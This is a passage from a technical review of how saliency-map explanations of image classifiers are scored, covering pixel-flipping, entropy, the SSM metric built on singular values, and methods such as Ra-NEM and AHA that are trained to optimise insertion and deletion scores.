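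Only MAS detects the added constant. Walker and colleagues confirmed this on 1,000 images from each of two datasets. Adding a constant to the maps changed the MAS scores by 20% to 28% and left five scores based on order unchanged. They also show a photograph of a warplane for which a noisy map from a version of Integrated Gradients scored higher than guided backpropagation on insertion (0.992 to 0.975) but lower once the penalty was included (0.809 to 0.908). They consider the ranking with the penalty correct, though they judged the first map noisy by eye. MAS can't score every image. *FRInGe* (2026), which uses MAS to test a new version of Integrated Gradients, leaves out images where the model is no more confident in the original than in a blurred copy.

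A stricter alternative is infidelity, which Shanklin and colleagues discuss. It is the average squared difference between the change in output that a map predicts and the actual change. Infidelity would penalise both the added constant and the fourth powers. But it would also penalise an otherwise correct map whose relevances were ten times too large, so it only suits methods whose relevances are in the same units as the output.

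Redundant evidence can also lower the deletion correlation of a correct map. In the earlier model where A and B hold the same evidence and C adds 2, the Shapley values are 5, 5 and 2. Removing A changes nothing, removing B then lowers the output by 10, and removing C lowers it by 2. The deletion correlation is only 0.33, although the map divides the credit correctly. SaCo also scores this map poorly, because removing either A or B alone has no effect.

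Measuring the correlation along a sorted sequence has a further weakness. The relevances always decrease along the sequence, so any model whose output collapses early produces a positive correlation. Suppose the output falls from 10 to 0 as soon as any pixel is black, because the damaged image looks unfamiliar. Every arrangement of the relevances 4, 3, 2 and 1 then has a deletion correlation of 0.77, including the reversed map. If the output recovers only when the last pixel is restored, every arrangement has an insertion correlation of −0.77.

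Real models can come close to this. In an example from Wu and colleagues, removing the top 30% of pixels lowered a vision transformer's confidence by more than 0.9 for all three heat maps they compared, including a random one. The bird benchmark shows the same pattern of signs. Deletion correlation was 0.57 for RISE and between 0.31 and 0.36 for the other five methods, while insertion correlation was slightly negative for all six, from −0.12 to −0.04. Gomez and colleagues conclude that nobody has designed these methods to be calibrated, which may be true, but the same signs could also appear if confidence collapses early during deletion and recovers late during insertion. The benchmark has no random map for comparison, so RISE's higher deletion correlation is hard to interpret, especially since its deletion area was only fourth best.

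The faithfulness correlation of Bhatt and colleagues removes many random sets of pixels, all of the same size, instead of removing pixels in order of relevance. It then correlates the total relevance of each set with the drop in output. A wrong map therefore gains nothing from an early collapse in the output. But adding a constant to every relevance doesn't change the score, because it raises every total by the same amount. The score is also always an estimate from a small sample, because there are too many possible sets to test them all.

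## A test against stability and sensitivity to the target class

All the scores so far apply to the heat map for one target class. They can't measure target sensitivity directly, because it depends on how the map changes when we explain a different class. Maess and colleagues compute a heat map of the same image for every class the network can predict. From all these maps together, they compute one number for stability and one for target sensitivity, and they check whether pixel-flipping and entropy are best at the same settings.

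### One column for each class

Suppose a model has $h$ classes, and $E(z_j)$ is the heat map for the output $z_j$ of class $j$, written as a list of $d$ relevances. Maess and colleagues divide each map by the sum of its relevances:

$$R_{\cdot|j} = \frac{E(z_j)}{\sum_{i=1}^{d} E_i(z_j)}$$

The results form the columns of a matrix $R$, the redistribution matrix. For VGG16, with one relevance per pixel, it has 50,176 rows and 1,000 columns. Every column adds up to 1. If a map has no negative relevances, each number in its column is the share of the class's output that the map assigns to the corresponding pixel.

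Multiplying the matrix by a list $y$ of class scores gives a heat map, $E(y) = Ry$. If $y$ contains the cockatoo's score and zeros for all other classes, the heat map explains "cockatoo". If $y$ also contains the macaw's score with a minus sign, the heat map explains why the model scores one bird higher than the other. The properties of $R$ therefore apply to any question of this kind about the image.

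### What singular values measure

The length of a list of numbers is the square root of the sum of their squares. Multiplying the list by a matrix usually changes its length, and the matrix's singular values describe by how much. If we multiply every list of class scores of length 1 by $R$, the longest heat map we get has length $\sigma_1$, the largest singular value. The second, $\sigma_2$, is the length of the longest heat map we can get from lists of length 1 at right angles to the one that gave $\sigma_1$, and so on.

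With two classes, the lists of length 1 form a circle, and the matrix turns the circle into an ellipse. The singular values are half the ellipse's length and half its width. If $\sigma_2 = 0$, the ellipse flattens into a line, and every list of class scores gives the same heat map, apart from a scaling factor.

In general, a heat map is a sum of fixed pixel patterns $u_i$:

$$E(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \sigma_i \, (v_i^\top y) \, u_i$$

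Each $v_i$ is a mixture of classes, and $v_i^\top y$ measures how much of that mixture is in $y$. The number of patterns, $K$, is the smaller of $d$ and $h$, which is 1,000 for VGG16.

### Stability, sensitivity and their product

Maess and colleagues measure stability as $1/\sigma_1$. For any list of class scores, the norm of the resulting heat map is at most $\sigma_1$ times the norm of the list. Large positive and negative relevances that cancel increase the map's norm without changing its total, so a small $\sigma_1$ limits this kind of noise. Other researchers use the word differently. *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics* (Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert, 2025), for example, uses it to describe how much explanations depend on the randomness of training.

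For target sensitivity, they use the Euclidean norm of all the singular values, because the maps for different classes can only differ if more than one singular value is above zero. The stability-sensitivity metric (SSM) is the product of the two:

$$\text{SSM} = \frac{1}{\sigma_1} \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{K} \sigma_i^2}$$

A higher SSM is better. An image of four pixels shows how SSM behaves. The first two pixels contain a monkey, the last two contain a spoon, and the model has one class for each.

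| Pair of maps | Monkey | Spoon | Stability | Sensitivity | SSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | ½, ½, 0, 0 | 0, 0, ½, ½ | 1.41 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| Uniform | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 1.41 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Both on the monkey | ½, ½, 0, 0 | ½, ½, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noisy | 3, −2, 3, −3 | 3, −3, −2, 3 | 0.18 | 7.87 | 1.41 |

SSM correctly scores the separate maps above the two pairs that don't change with the class. The sensitivity factor alone doesn't, because it is 1.00 both for the separate maps and when both maps highlight the monkey. Maess and colleagues note that this factor equals the square root of the sum of the squared entries in the matrix, so it depends on the length of each class's map but not on whether the maps differ. When both maps highlight the monkey, stability gets worse because identical maps reinforce each other and raise $\sigma_1$. Only the product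 measures how much the maps differ, so the separate curves for the two factors need careful reading.

The square of SSM is easier to interpret than SSM because it is an effective number of different heat maps, much as $\exp(H)$ is an effective number of pixels. If $k$ singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the square is $k$. It is two for the separate maps and one for the uniform pair.

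### Why a larger gamma makes LRP more stable

Raising gamma reduces the large, cancelling relevances in LRP maps, and Maess and colleagues prove a limit on how large the relevances can grow. Since LRP passes relevance back one layer at a time, its redistribution matrix is a product of one matrix per layer, and they bound each layer separately:

1. Let $p$ be the sum of the positive contributions to a neuron and $n$ the size of the negative ones. An active neuron has $p > n$.
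2. With gamma, one unit of relevance splits into positive and negative shares whose absolute values add up to $\frac{(1+\gamma)p + n}{(1+\gamma)p - n}$.
3. Writing $c = n/p$ turns this into $\frac{1 + \gamma + c}{1 + \gamma - c}$.
4. The neuron with the largest $c$ sets the limit for its layer, and the limits of the $L$ layers multiply.

The result is

$$\|E(y)\|_1 \le F_1 F_2 \cdots F_L \, \|y\|_1, \qquad F_l = \frac{1 + \gamma + c_l}{1 + \gamma - c_l}$$

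where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values, $c_l$ is the largest $c$ in layer $l$ and $F_l$ is the factor for that layer. Every factor shrinks as gamma grows. For the earlier neuron with contributions of +10 and −9, $c$ is 0.9. Its factor is 19 when gamma is 0, 13.9 when it is 0.04 and 5.5 when it is 0.3. Over three such layers, the limit falls from 6,859 with no gamma to 166 with a gamma of 0.3. Further increases help less, since a gamma of 0.6 lowers the single-layer factor only to 3.6.

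The bound uses sums of absolute values, whereas stability uses $\sigma_1$, which can be up to $\sqrt{h}$ times the bound, a factor of about 32 with 1,000 classes. The formula also assumes the gamma rule in every layer, but on VGG16 Maess and colleagues used it only in the first three blocks of layers. The proof explains why stability should improve with gamma, but only an experiment can show how much it improves in a real network.

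### The experiments

Maess and colleagues tested a ready-made VGG16 on ImageNet and a small network on MNIST. VGG16 had the correct class among its top five predictions for 90% of the images. The MNIST network had an accuracy of 98% and 11 layers, more than the task needs, which made it harder to explain. They used 100 images for each network.

They tried 11 values of gamma for LRP on ImageNet and 80 on MNIST. For SmoothGrad they tried four noise levels $s$ and averaged only 10 noisy copies, although Smilkov and colleagues had found that maps kept improving up to about 50 copies. Integrated Gradients used 10 steps from a black image. Shapley value sampling, which they ran only on MNIST, also replaced removed pixels with black.

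For PF-AUC, they removed the top 5% of pixels, which is about 39 pixels on MNIST and 2,500 on ImageNet, counting the three colour channels as one pixel. They filled the gaps with an inpainting algorithm that used the surrounding 3 or 5 pixels. As with ROAD, this could penalise maps whose top pixels are scattered.

SSM takes much more computation than entropy, because it needs a map for every class. On VGG16, it takes 1,000 backward passes per image for LRP and 10,000 for SmoothGrad with 10 copies. Shapley value sampling needs no extra runs of the model, since each run returns the scores of all the classes.

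### The best settings by each score

The table gives the median over 100 images at the best setting for each score.

| Dataset and score | LRP | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Shapley sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, SSM (higher is better) | 1.24 at γ = 0.04 | 1.31 at s = 0.32 | 1.26 | – |
| ImageNet, PF-AUC (lower is better) | 4.81 at γ = 0.3 | 4.81 at s = 0.1 | 5.03 | – |
| ImageNet, entropy (lower is better) | 10.99 at γ = 0.3 | 11.38 at s = 0.03 | 11.14 | – |
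| MNIST, SSM (higher is better) | 1.18 at γ = 0.04 | 1.00 at s = 0.32 | 1.00 | 1.18 |
| MNIST, PF-AUC (lower is better) | 3.53 at γ = 0.07 | 5.10 at s = 0.32 | 4.58 | 3.49 |
| MNIST, entropy (lower is better) | 4.61 at γ = 0.10 | 5.80 at s = 0.03 | 4.60 | 4.60 |

For LRP on MNIST, the three scores nearly agree on the best gamma, which lies between 0.04 and 0.10. On ImageNet, PF-AUC and entropy are both best at 0.3, more than seven times the value at which SSM peaks. Maess and colleagues use 0.3 as their example of a gamma that is too high. Tuning LRP on this network with either or both of the older scores would therefore produce maps that their paper describes as insensitive.

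The paper's text is hard to reconcile with this, because it says that PF-AUC and entropy are both best at intermediate values of gamma. A value of 0.3 may be intermediate if the tested range extended well beyond it, but the paper also uses 0.3 as its example of the high extreme. A misprint that the publisher later corrected can't explain the discrepancy, because the table in the published version (in the conference volume *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Guidotti, Schmid and Longo, 2025) also has 0.3 for both scores.

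The table doesn't include the PF-AUC or entropy at a gamma of 0.04, so choosing the more sensitive maps could worsen these scores a lot or hardly at all. With only 100 images, a small difference could come from the choice of images.

For SmoothGrad on ImageNet, the best noise level $s$ is 0.03 by entropy, 0.1 by PF-AUC and 0.32 by SSM. On MNIST, it is 0.03 by entropy and 0.32 by both PF-AUC and SSM, but SSM hardly changed with $s$, so its best setting means little. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-Based Explanation Methods* also examines how SmoothGrad's explanations depend on its noise settings.

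The scores differ on methods as well as settings. On ImageNet, SSM ranks SmoothGrad first, Integrated Gradients second and LRP last, and entropy reverses this order. PF-AUC ties LRP with SmoothGrad and puts Integrated Gradients last. On MNIST, SSM is closer to PF-AUC, since both put Shapley sampling and LRP ahead of the other two methods. Entropy ties Integrated Gradients with Shapley sampling at 4.60, although PF-AUC is 4.58 for Integrated Gradients and 3.49 for Shapley sampling. The two methods spread the relevance over a similar number of pixels, but the pixels that Shapley sampling ranks highest affect the model's output more.

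The units of both older scores are uncertain. For the ImageNet entropies, including LRP's 10.99, the paper gives neither the base of the logarithm nor the treatment of the colour channels. The PF-AUC scores can't be average probabilities, because those never exceed 1. They could be average logits or sums over the removal steps. This doesn't change which settings score best, but it makes it hard to judge whether a gap such as 4.81 to 5.03 is large.

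### Why entropy partly tracks both properties

Maess and colleagues expected entropy to measure only noise, and therefore stability. They found that it also rises with too much smoothing, because an insensitive map usually spreads relevance over too many pixels. Entropy is therefore high at both extremes of gamma and lower in between. They conclude that entropy is "a fairly holistic measure of explanation quality".

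Their own results don't fully support that description. Spread is only a symptom of low target sensitivity, and a map can be insensitive without spreading its relevance. In the four-pixel example, two maps that both highlight the monkey have the same low entropy as two maps that highlight the right objects. The gamma with the best entropy on ImageNet also suggests that LRP maps lose sensitivity before their relevance spreads enough to raise the entropy.

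Entropy fails for a different reason with lightly smoothed SmoothGrad maps, which have low entropy although Maess and colleagues call them highly unstable. They attribute the low entropy to the normalisation, which lets a few extreme values hide the rest of the noise, as in the earlier random map with 100 spikes.

The redistribution matrix preserves the size of the noise because its columns use the signed sum instead. For example, the maps ½, ½, 0, 0 and 10, −9, 0, 0 both add up to 1. Their entropy is also the same, 0.69, because the shares are 0.50 and 0.50 in the first map and 0.53 and 0.47 in the second. With a single class, $\sigma_1$ is the length of the map, which is 0.71 for the first and 13.5 for the second, so the second map is 19 times less stable. A researcher who wants to detect this kind of noise should use $\sigma_1$ or compare the sum of absolute relevances with the signed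 sum.

### Neither older score uses another class's map

The results on LRP and SmoothGrad come from two networks, but a more general argument shows that PF-AUC and entropy can't measure target sensitivity. Suppose we keep the cockatoo's heat map and replace the maps of the other 999 classes with copies of it:

1. PF-AUC stays the same, because it depends only on the cockatoo's map and the model's output for "cockatoo".
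2. Entropy stays the same, because it depends only on the cockatoo's map.
3. SSM falls to 1, its lowest possible value, because all the columns of the matrix are now identical.

The new set of maps has no target sensitivity at all, yet the scores for the cockatoo are as good as before.

PF-AUC can still detect some insensitive maps indirectly. In the photograph of a monkey and a spoon, a map for "monkey" that ranks the spoon's pixels first would get a poor score, because removing the spoon hardly lowers the output for "monkey". This doesn't work if a photograph contains only one object. A method that highlights the bird for every class can get a good PF-AUC for "cockatoo", and the test doesn't show that its map for "park bench" is the same.

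Running pixel-flipping separately for several classes, each with its own map and output, would expose more of these cases. But researchers usually explain only the class that the model predicts, as Samek and colleagues did.

### Where the sensitivity goes

Maess and colleagues also split individual heat maps into the contributions of different singular values, using the class "paddle" on one photograph and gammas of 0.04 and 0.11. One picture shows the contribution of the largest singular value, and three others show those of singular values 2 to 10, 11 to 100 and 101 to 1,000.

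At the higher gamma, the leading singular values account for more of the heat map and the small ones contribute little. The leading patterns also look less noisy. The maps of all the classes mix the same patterns, so they have fewer ways to differ when only a few patterns matter. This explains how the same change can remove noise and reduce target sensitivity. This analysis covers only one image, but splitting a map this way is useful because it shows which parts of the map belong to the strongest shared patterns.

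### How far SSM can be trusted

The disagreement over gamma and $s$ counts against the older scores only if SSM is a good measure. Several limits can be inferred from SSM's formula, but Maess and colleagues did not test them.

SSM ranges from 1, when all the maps have the same pattern, to $\sqrt{h}$, when all the singular values are equal. The maximum is 31.6 for ImageNet and 3.16 for MNIST, so the reported values of 1.00 to 1.31 are near the minimum. Squaring the highest value gives 1.7 effective maps out of a possible 1,000.

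We can also express the SSM values as an overlap between maps, measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for patterns at right angles. If all 1,000 columns have the same length and every pair has the same similarity, an SSM of 1.24 corresponds to a similarity of 0.65, and an SSM of 1.31 to 0.58. The gap between the best LRP and SmoothGrad maps is therefore modest.

A low SSM isn't necessarily a fault. ImageNet has dozens of bird classes, and a network may use the same head and feathers as evidence for many of them, so accurate maps for those classes would overlap a lot. Nobody knows what SSM a perfect set of maps would have on these images, so a higher value doesn't always mean more accurate maps.

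SSM also ignores where the relevance is and which class it belongs to. The singular values don't change if we shuffle the pixels of all the maps in the same way, or if we swap two maps so that the monkey's map highlights the spoon and the spoon's map highlights the monkey. SSM measures how different the maps are, but it can't show that any of them is right. Pixel-flipping would detect both errors, which is a good reason to use SSM alongside it instead of in its place.

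The treatment of noise is a more serious problem, because stability is supposed to be half of what SSM measures. If noise makes every singular value ten times larger, stability falls to a tenth, the sensitivity factor rises tenfold, and SSM stays the same. This is why the noisy pair of maps in the four-pixel example has the same SSM as the correct pair, although its stability is about eight times lower.

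The effect is much larger with more classes. Suppose we give each of the 1,000 classes its own strong random noise, with positive and negative values, and adjust it so that every map still adds up to 1. The columns are then nearly orthogonal, and SSM is about 28, far above the score of any real method in the experiments.

Without that adjustment, the same noise scores very differently. If its values are drawn with mean zero, each map's sum is random and may fall close to zero, and dividing by it makes the column very long. A column's length is about $1/|Z|$, where $Z$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. Among 1,000 classes, a few draws are usually so close to zero that their columns dominate the matrix. The median SSM for such noise is about 1.27, higher than the 1.24 of the best LRP maps and close to the 1.26 of Integrated Gradients.

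Real maps could have the same problem. LRP relevances add up roughly to the class score, and some of VGG16's 1,000 scores may be close to zero. SmoothGrad's relevances don't have to add up to the score. A low SSM could therefore mean that the maps are similar, or that one class with a tiny sum dominates the rest. This ambiguity affects the value of 1.00 for SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients on MNIST. Maess and colleagues don't report the sums or include a control with random heat maps, which would have shown how much of each score comes from the division.

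In practice, SSM probably does penalise some noise. For LRP, it peaked at a gamma of 0.04 instead of at the lowest, noisiest values, probably because the noise in LRP maps isn't independent across classes. If a neuron deep in the network has contributions of +10 and −9, it adds the same cancelling pattern to the map of every class that passes relevance through it. This shared pattern raises $\sigma_1$ more than the other singular values, so SSM falls. SSM wouldn't detect noise that differs between classes, and the experiments don't separate the two kinds.

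Stability also counts fine detail as noise even when the model uses it. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, point out that networks like VGG16 respond sharply to small changes and sometimes rely on individual pixels. They argue that methods such as Grad-CAM get smoother maps by explaining a substitute for the original model, which makes the maps less faithful. Their analysis is also "spectral", but it concerns coarse and fine detail within a map rather than differences between classes, so it doesn't test SSM. No one appears to have published a replication of the comparison by Maess and colleagues, so their best values of gamma and $s$ rest on two networks and 200 images.

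## What happens when explanations are tuned to a score

Optimizing heat maps for a score is one way to find out what the score rewards. If pixel-flipping measures faithfulness, a method trained on it should produce faithful maps, and any faults in those maps suggest what the score fails to measure.

### Turning the area into a choice of k pixels

In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) train a small network to predict heat maps that score well on insertion. Their method, Ra-NEM, keeps an image classifier fixed and feeds its internal representations to this network.

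Computing the insertion area pixel by pixel takes far too many runs of the classifier to repeat during training. But the area is only an average. If $\text{top}_k(a)$ is the set of the $k$ highest-ranked pixels in map $a$, and $f(x_T)$ is the output when only the pixels in set $T$ are intact, then

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{ins}} = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{k=1}^{d} f\left(x_{\text{top}_k(a)}\right)$$

This equals the expected output for a $k$ drawn at random. Ra-NEM can therefore draw a few values of $k$, keep the top $k$ pixels each time and adjust the map to raise the output. It uses six values per image, one from each sixth of the range.

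Møller and colleagues also prove a bound on the error of such estimates. For outputs between 0 and 1, an estimate from 200 random values of $k$ is within 0.1 of the true area with at least 96% probability. With six values, the bound guarantees nothing about a single image, but the errors average out over many training steps.

A second difficulty is that picking the top $k$ pixels has no useful gradient. A tiny change in relevance usually leaves the selection as it was, and occasionally it swaps two pixels all at once. Ra-NEM handles this in two steps:

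1. It adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution to every relevance and keeps the $k$ largest sums. This "Gumbel top-k trick" amounts to drawing $k$ pixels one after another without replacement, where pixel $i$ comes first with probability $e^{a_i} / \sum_j e^{a_j}$. It takes one sort, however large $k$ is.
2. The classifier receives an image masked with zeros and ones, but the gradient calculation pretends that the mask is a smooth curve centred on the $k$-th value.

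With relevances of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the most relevant pixel comes first in 64% of draws, so other orders also occur during training. The pixels outside the selection are replaced with zeros, noise or blur, chosen at random.

This training always keeps the top pixels and replaces the rest, whereas the standard deletion test removes the top pixels first. When evidence is redundant, as with the earlier pixels A and B, one copy is enough to keep the output high, so training does little to make Ra-NEM rank the second copy near the top.

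In a published example using a photograph of a hammer, Ra-NEM highlights the shaft and the outline of the head. Møller and colleagues conclude that the classifier doesn't need most of the hammerhead. More precisely, it doesn't need the rest of the head when the outline is visible, but it might still recognise the hammer from the rest of the head if the outline were missing.

### When one ranking is best for every k

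A heat map gives a single ranking, but the best 100 pixels for preserving the output need not be among the best 200. Let $T_k^*$ be the set of $k$ pixels that keeps the output highest. Møller and colleagues call the problem monotone if each best set contains the previous one:

$$T_k^* \subset T_{k+1}^* \quad \text{for every } k$$

If one ranking gives the best set of $k$ pixels for every $k$, it also has the largest possible insertion area. Additive models have such a ranking, because their best set always consists of the $k$ pixels with the largest contributions.

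When pixels' effects depend on each other, a single ranking may not give the best set of pixels at every size. Suppose pixel A adds 5 to the output, while B and C add 8 but only if both are present. The best single pixel is A and the best pair is B and C, so a ranking that starts with the best pixel cannot also start with the best pair.

| Ranking | Outputs for k = 1, 2, 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|
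| A, B, C | 5, 5, 13 | 7.7 |
| B, C, A | 0, 8, 13 | 7.0 |

The first ranking has the largest area of any order, but its top two pixels, A and B, preserve an output of only 5, when a different pair would preserve 8.

Møller and colleagues concede that monotonicity is unrealistic for many models, but point out that Ra-NEM can run without it, since training still optimizes the ranking to work well on average over $k$. They also argue that anyone who draws a single heat map implicitly assumes monotonicity. This is a fair point about how people read heat maps, but the top pixels of a high-scoring map still may not be the best set of their size.

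### How Ra-NEM scores

The tests used 1,000 ImageNet photographs outside the 10,000 training images. The score is the area under the insertion curve, where pixels not yet inserted are blurred, minus the area under the deletion curve, where deleted pixels are set to zero.

The paper is inconsistent about the deletion curve. Its text describes removing pixels in order of decreasing relevance, but its formula removes the least relevant pixels first. If the tests had followed the formula, the score would equal the average of two other scores that the paper reports for the network ConvNeXt, one using zeros for both curves and one using blur for both. For Integrated Gradients, that average is 0.176, but the reported score is 0.332. Unless the two sets of results come from different images, the tests did not follow the formula and probably used the standard deletion curve, which removes the most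 relevant pixels first.

These are the results for Ra-NEM and four of the eight other methods:

| Method | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | VGG16 | Vision transformer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.607 | 0.468 | 0.395 | 0.506 | 0.494 |
| IBA | 0.531 | 0.311 | 0.522 | – | 0.455 |
| RISE | 0.568 | 0.253 | 0.532 | 0.336 | 0.422 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.484 | 0.321 | 0.502 | 0.254 | 0.390 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.397 | 0.332 | 0.313 | 0.456 | 0.374 |

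IBA (Information Bottleneck Attribution) runs a separate optimisation for each image. Its average covers only three networks. Ra-NEM averages 0.490 on those three, so the gap between the two methods is slightly smaller than it looks.

Ra-NEM's leads on individual networks are also less certain than its lead on average. When Møller and colleagues retrained it five times for ResNet50, it scored between 0.581 and 0.602, with a mean of 0.591. All five scores are below the 0.607 in the main results, and the mean is only 0.023 above RISE. They describe most differences on single networks as highly significant, but not those between Ra-NEM and the runner-up on ResNet50 and the vision transformer.

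Training an explanation method on a score doesn't guarantee that it will rank first on that score. On VGG16, Ra-NEM came fifth, even though it was trained for insertion and most of the other methods were not. Møller and colleagues suggest that smooth maps may suit VGG16, and that Ra-NEM sometimes highlights the wrong area because it predicts each map in one pass without checking it against the classifier's output. They didn't test either suggestion separately.

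To check the effect of the removal method, they scored three methods on ConvNeXt with the same replacement for both curves:

| Replacement | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.466 | 0.267 | 0.191 |
| Noise | 0.429 | 0.266 | 0.138 |
| Blur | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.160 |

Ra-NEM scores best with all three pixel replacements, but blur cuts its lead over RISE from 0.20 to 0.06. RISE beats Integrated Gradients with all three replacements but loses to it in the main test, which mixes zeros and blur, although Møller and colleagues call the ranking stable. Ra-NEM was also trained on these three replacements, so the check can't show how it would do with an unfamiliar one, such as inpainting.

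### Why the entropy of a Ra-NEM map means little

Møller and colleagues stress that Ra-NEM only ranks pixels. A pixel with twice the value of another doesn't have twice the effect on the classifier. Relevance entropy depends entirely on the sizes of the values, so it has no meaning of its own for such a map.

During training, the sizes of the relevances affect how well the pixel order withstands noise. If we multiply the relevances 4, 3, 2 and 1 by three, the top pixel comes first in 95% of noisy draws instead of 64%. Larger gaps therefore reflect how firmly training has settled the order. The multiplication doesn't change the entropy, but Ra-NEM then rescales each finished map to run from 0 to 1, which can change it. A low entropy would therefore not show that the classifier relied on few pixels.

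### Learning to rank regions

*Learn to Rank* introduces a similar method, Amortized Hybrid Attribution (AHA). Unlike Ra-NEM, AHA trains on both curves, minimising the deletion area minus the insertion area. The deletion term rewards a map for ranking both copies of redundant evidence near the top, so AHA should leave out less redundant evidence than Ra-NEM.

AHA replaces sorting with a soft version. For $N$ regions, it compares each region's relevance with evenly spaced target values from 1 down to $1/N$. It enters the results in a table with a row for each rank and a column for each region, then repeatedly rescales the rows and columns until each sums to 1. An entry close to 1 means the region clearly belongs at that rank. Adding the first $k$ rows gives a soft mask of the top $k$ regions, and this mask has a gradient.

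The training ranks regions instead of pixels, on grids that vary from 7 by 7 to 28 by 28 cells. It shifts the grids at random and penalises isolated peaks in the map. According to the paper, it ranks regions because a network trained on single pixels could exploit fine-grained artefacts and target weaknesses of the classifier's architecture. The random dots that outscored Grad-CAM on VGG16 show the same problem. AHA's maps are compact partly because its designers trained it to prefer compact maps, so their compactness is weak evidence of what deletion and insertion reward by themselves.

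The paper also argues that spread-out maps would do badly in training, even though the score uses only the order, because regions with nearly equal relevance produce vague masks and flat curves. But values can be clearly separated and still spread out. With four regions, for example, the target values are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. These are the values of the earlier map 4, 3, 2, 1 divided by four, so they also give 3.6 effective pixels out of four.

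### Searching for the best LRP settings

Tuning can also mean choosing the settings of an existing method. In *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022) divided the layers of a VGG-13 network into four groups, from the first convolutions to the fully connected layers at the end. They tried six values of gamma between 0 and 10 in each group, giving 1,296 combinations. They ran each combination on the original network and on a "canonized" version, which merges the normalisation layers into their neighbours without changing the network's output.

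They measured faithfulness with AOPC, using blur as the replacement, and complexity with sparseness, a measure based on the Gini index. A different combination came out best on each score, and another did best on a test of whether relevance falls on the labelled object. All three combinations had a high gamma in the first layers, where it reduces noise. This fits the results of Maess and colleagues, who varied gamma in the early layers of VGG16 and found that the best value was higher under both PF-AUC and entropy than under SSM.

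Gamma in the fully connected layers had the most influence on how much the maps changed with the target class. The usual scores barely reflect this, as a comparison of two ready-made methods on the canonized VGG16 shows. Excitation Backprop is equivalent to LRP with an infinite gamma in every layer. LRP-ε+ is equivalent to it in the convolutional layers, but treats positive and negative contributions equally in the fully connected ones.

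| Measure | Excitation Backprop | LRP-ε+ |
|---|---|---|
| AOPC (higher is better) | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Sparseness (higher is sparser) | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Similarity to the map for a random other class (lower is better) | 1.00 | 0.54 |

LRP-ε+ does better than Excitation Backprop on both scores, but only by 0.03, even though Excitation Backprop gives practically the same map for every class. Someone who tuned LRP on these two scores could lose nearly all target sensitivity without noticing a large change in either.

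Canonization itself provides a useful test of sparseness, because it changes the heat map while the network's outputs stay the same. In this table, the first number in each cell is for the original network and the second is for the canonized one:

| Network and method | Sparseness | AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, LRP-ε+ | 0.51 → 0.62 | 0.36 → 0.39 |
| DenseNet121, Excitation Backprop | 0.66 → 0.62 | 0.15 → 0.31 |
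| EfficientNet-B0, Excitation Backprop | 0.85 → 0.70 | 0.24 → 0.27 |
| EfficientNet-B0, LRP-α2β1 | 0.75 → 0.77 | 0.29 → 0.20 |

On VGG16 both scores improve, but in the other three rows one improves while the other worsens. Pahde and colleagues found that many maps for the original DenseNet concentrated on small groups of pixels that didn't reflect the network's behaviour. Choosing the sparser map for that network would have meant accepting half the AOPC.

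### Training models to have concentrated maps

The adversarial training of Chalasani and colleagues takes a different route to sparse maps, by changing the classifier instead of the explanation method. They compared it with an L1 penalty, a standard technique that pushes a model's weights towards zero. The table gives the results for Integrated Gradients on three image datasets, the last of which contains small colour photographs:

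| Dataset | Gain in Gini index, adversarial training | Gain in Gini index, L1 penalty | Loss of accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.06 | 0.004 | 0.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.06 | 0.008 | 4.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.081 | 0.022 | 0.57% |

These experiments measured sparsity and accuracy but not faithfulness, so they don't show whether the sparser maps were better explanations. For a one-layer network, there is little doubt that they were, because the sparser maps follow directly from the sparser weights.

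In deep networks, sparser weights don't guarantee sparser maps, and the L1 penalty hardly affected the maps. Chalasani and colleagues infer that the gain from adversarial training need not come from sparser weights, which leaves its cause open. A removal test on the retrained network could show whether its map is faithful, but even a good result wouldn't be evidence about the original network.

Models can also be trained to have smooth maps. In *Fourier-transform-based attribution priors improve the interpretability and stability of deep learning models*, Tseng, Shrikumar and Kundaje studied networks that take DNA sequences as input. The networks' maps were often noisy and changed with the random starting weights. Their training method penalises relevance that varies rapidly along the sequence. This favours unbroken stretches of relevance, but not necessarily few relevant positions. A map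 with the same relevance everywhere would incur no penalty and would have the highest possible entropy.

### Scores that played no part in the tuning

When a method has been trained to optimize a score, scoring well on new images shows that the training worked. It is weak evidence that the saliency maps are faithful, because a method that exploited a flaw in the score would also do well. Scores that were not used in training are more informative.

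*Learn to Rank* makes such a comparison using a vision transformer and 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Besides AHA, it includes Metric-Driven Attributions (MDA), which optimises the order and size of the relevances for each image, and TIS, which measures the effect of removing sets of image patches but doesn't optimise a score. Each ROAD figure is the result of removing the least relevant pixels first minus the result of removing the most relevant first.

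| Method | Insertion minus deletion | ROAD difference |
|---|---|---|
| AHA | 0.716 | 0.555 |
| MDA | 0.624 | 0.498 |
| TIS | 0.565 | 0.543 |

AHA still ranks first, which is good evidence that its ranking isn't just an artefact of the training score. But its lead over TIS shrinks from 0.151 to 0.012, and MDA drops from second place to last. A difference of a given size may not mean the same thing on both scores, so AHA's two leads are hard to compare, but MDA's drop in rank doesn't depend on the scale.

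The advantage of tuning is also smaller in a broader test. On all 50,000 validation images, averaged over black, mean-colour and blurred replacements, TIS scored 0.496 on insertion minus deletion, AHA 0.473 and MDA 0.456. AHA overtook TIS only after three further training steps on each test image, which raised its score to 0.527. Those steps optimise approximate versions of the insertion and deletion curves on the same image used for scoring, so the gain is mostly evidence that the optimisation worked.

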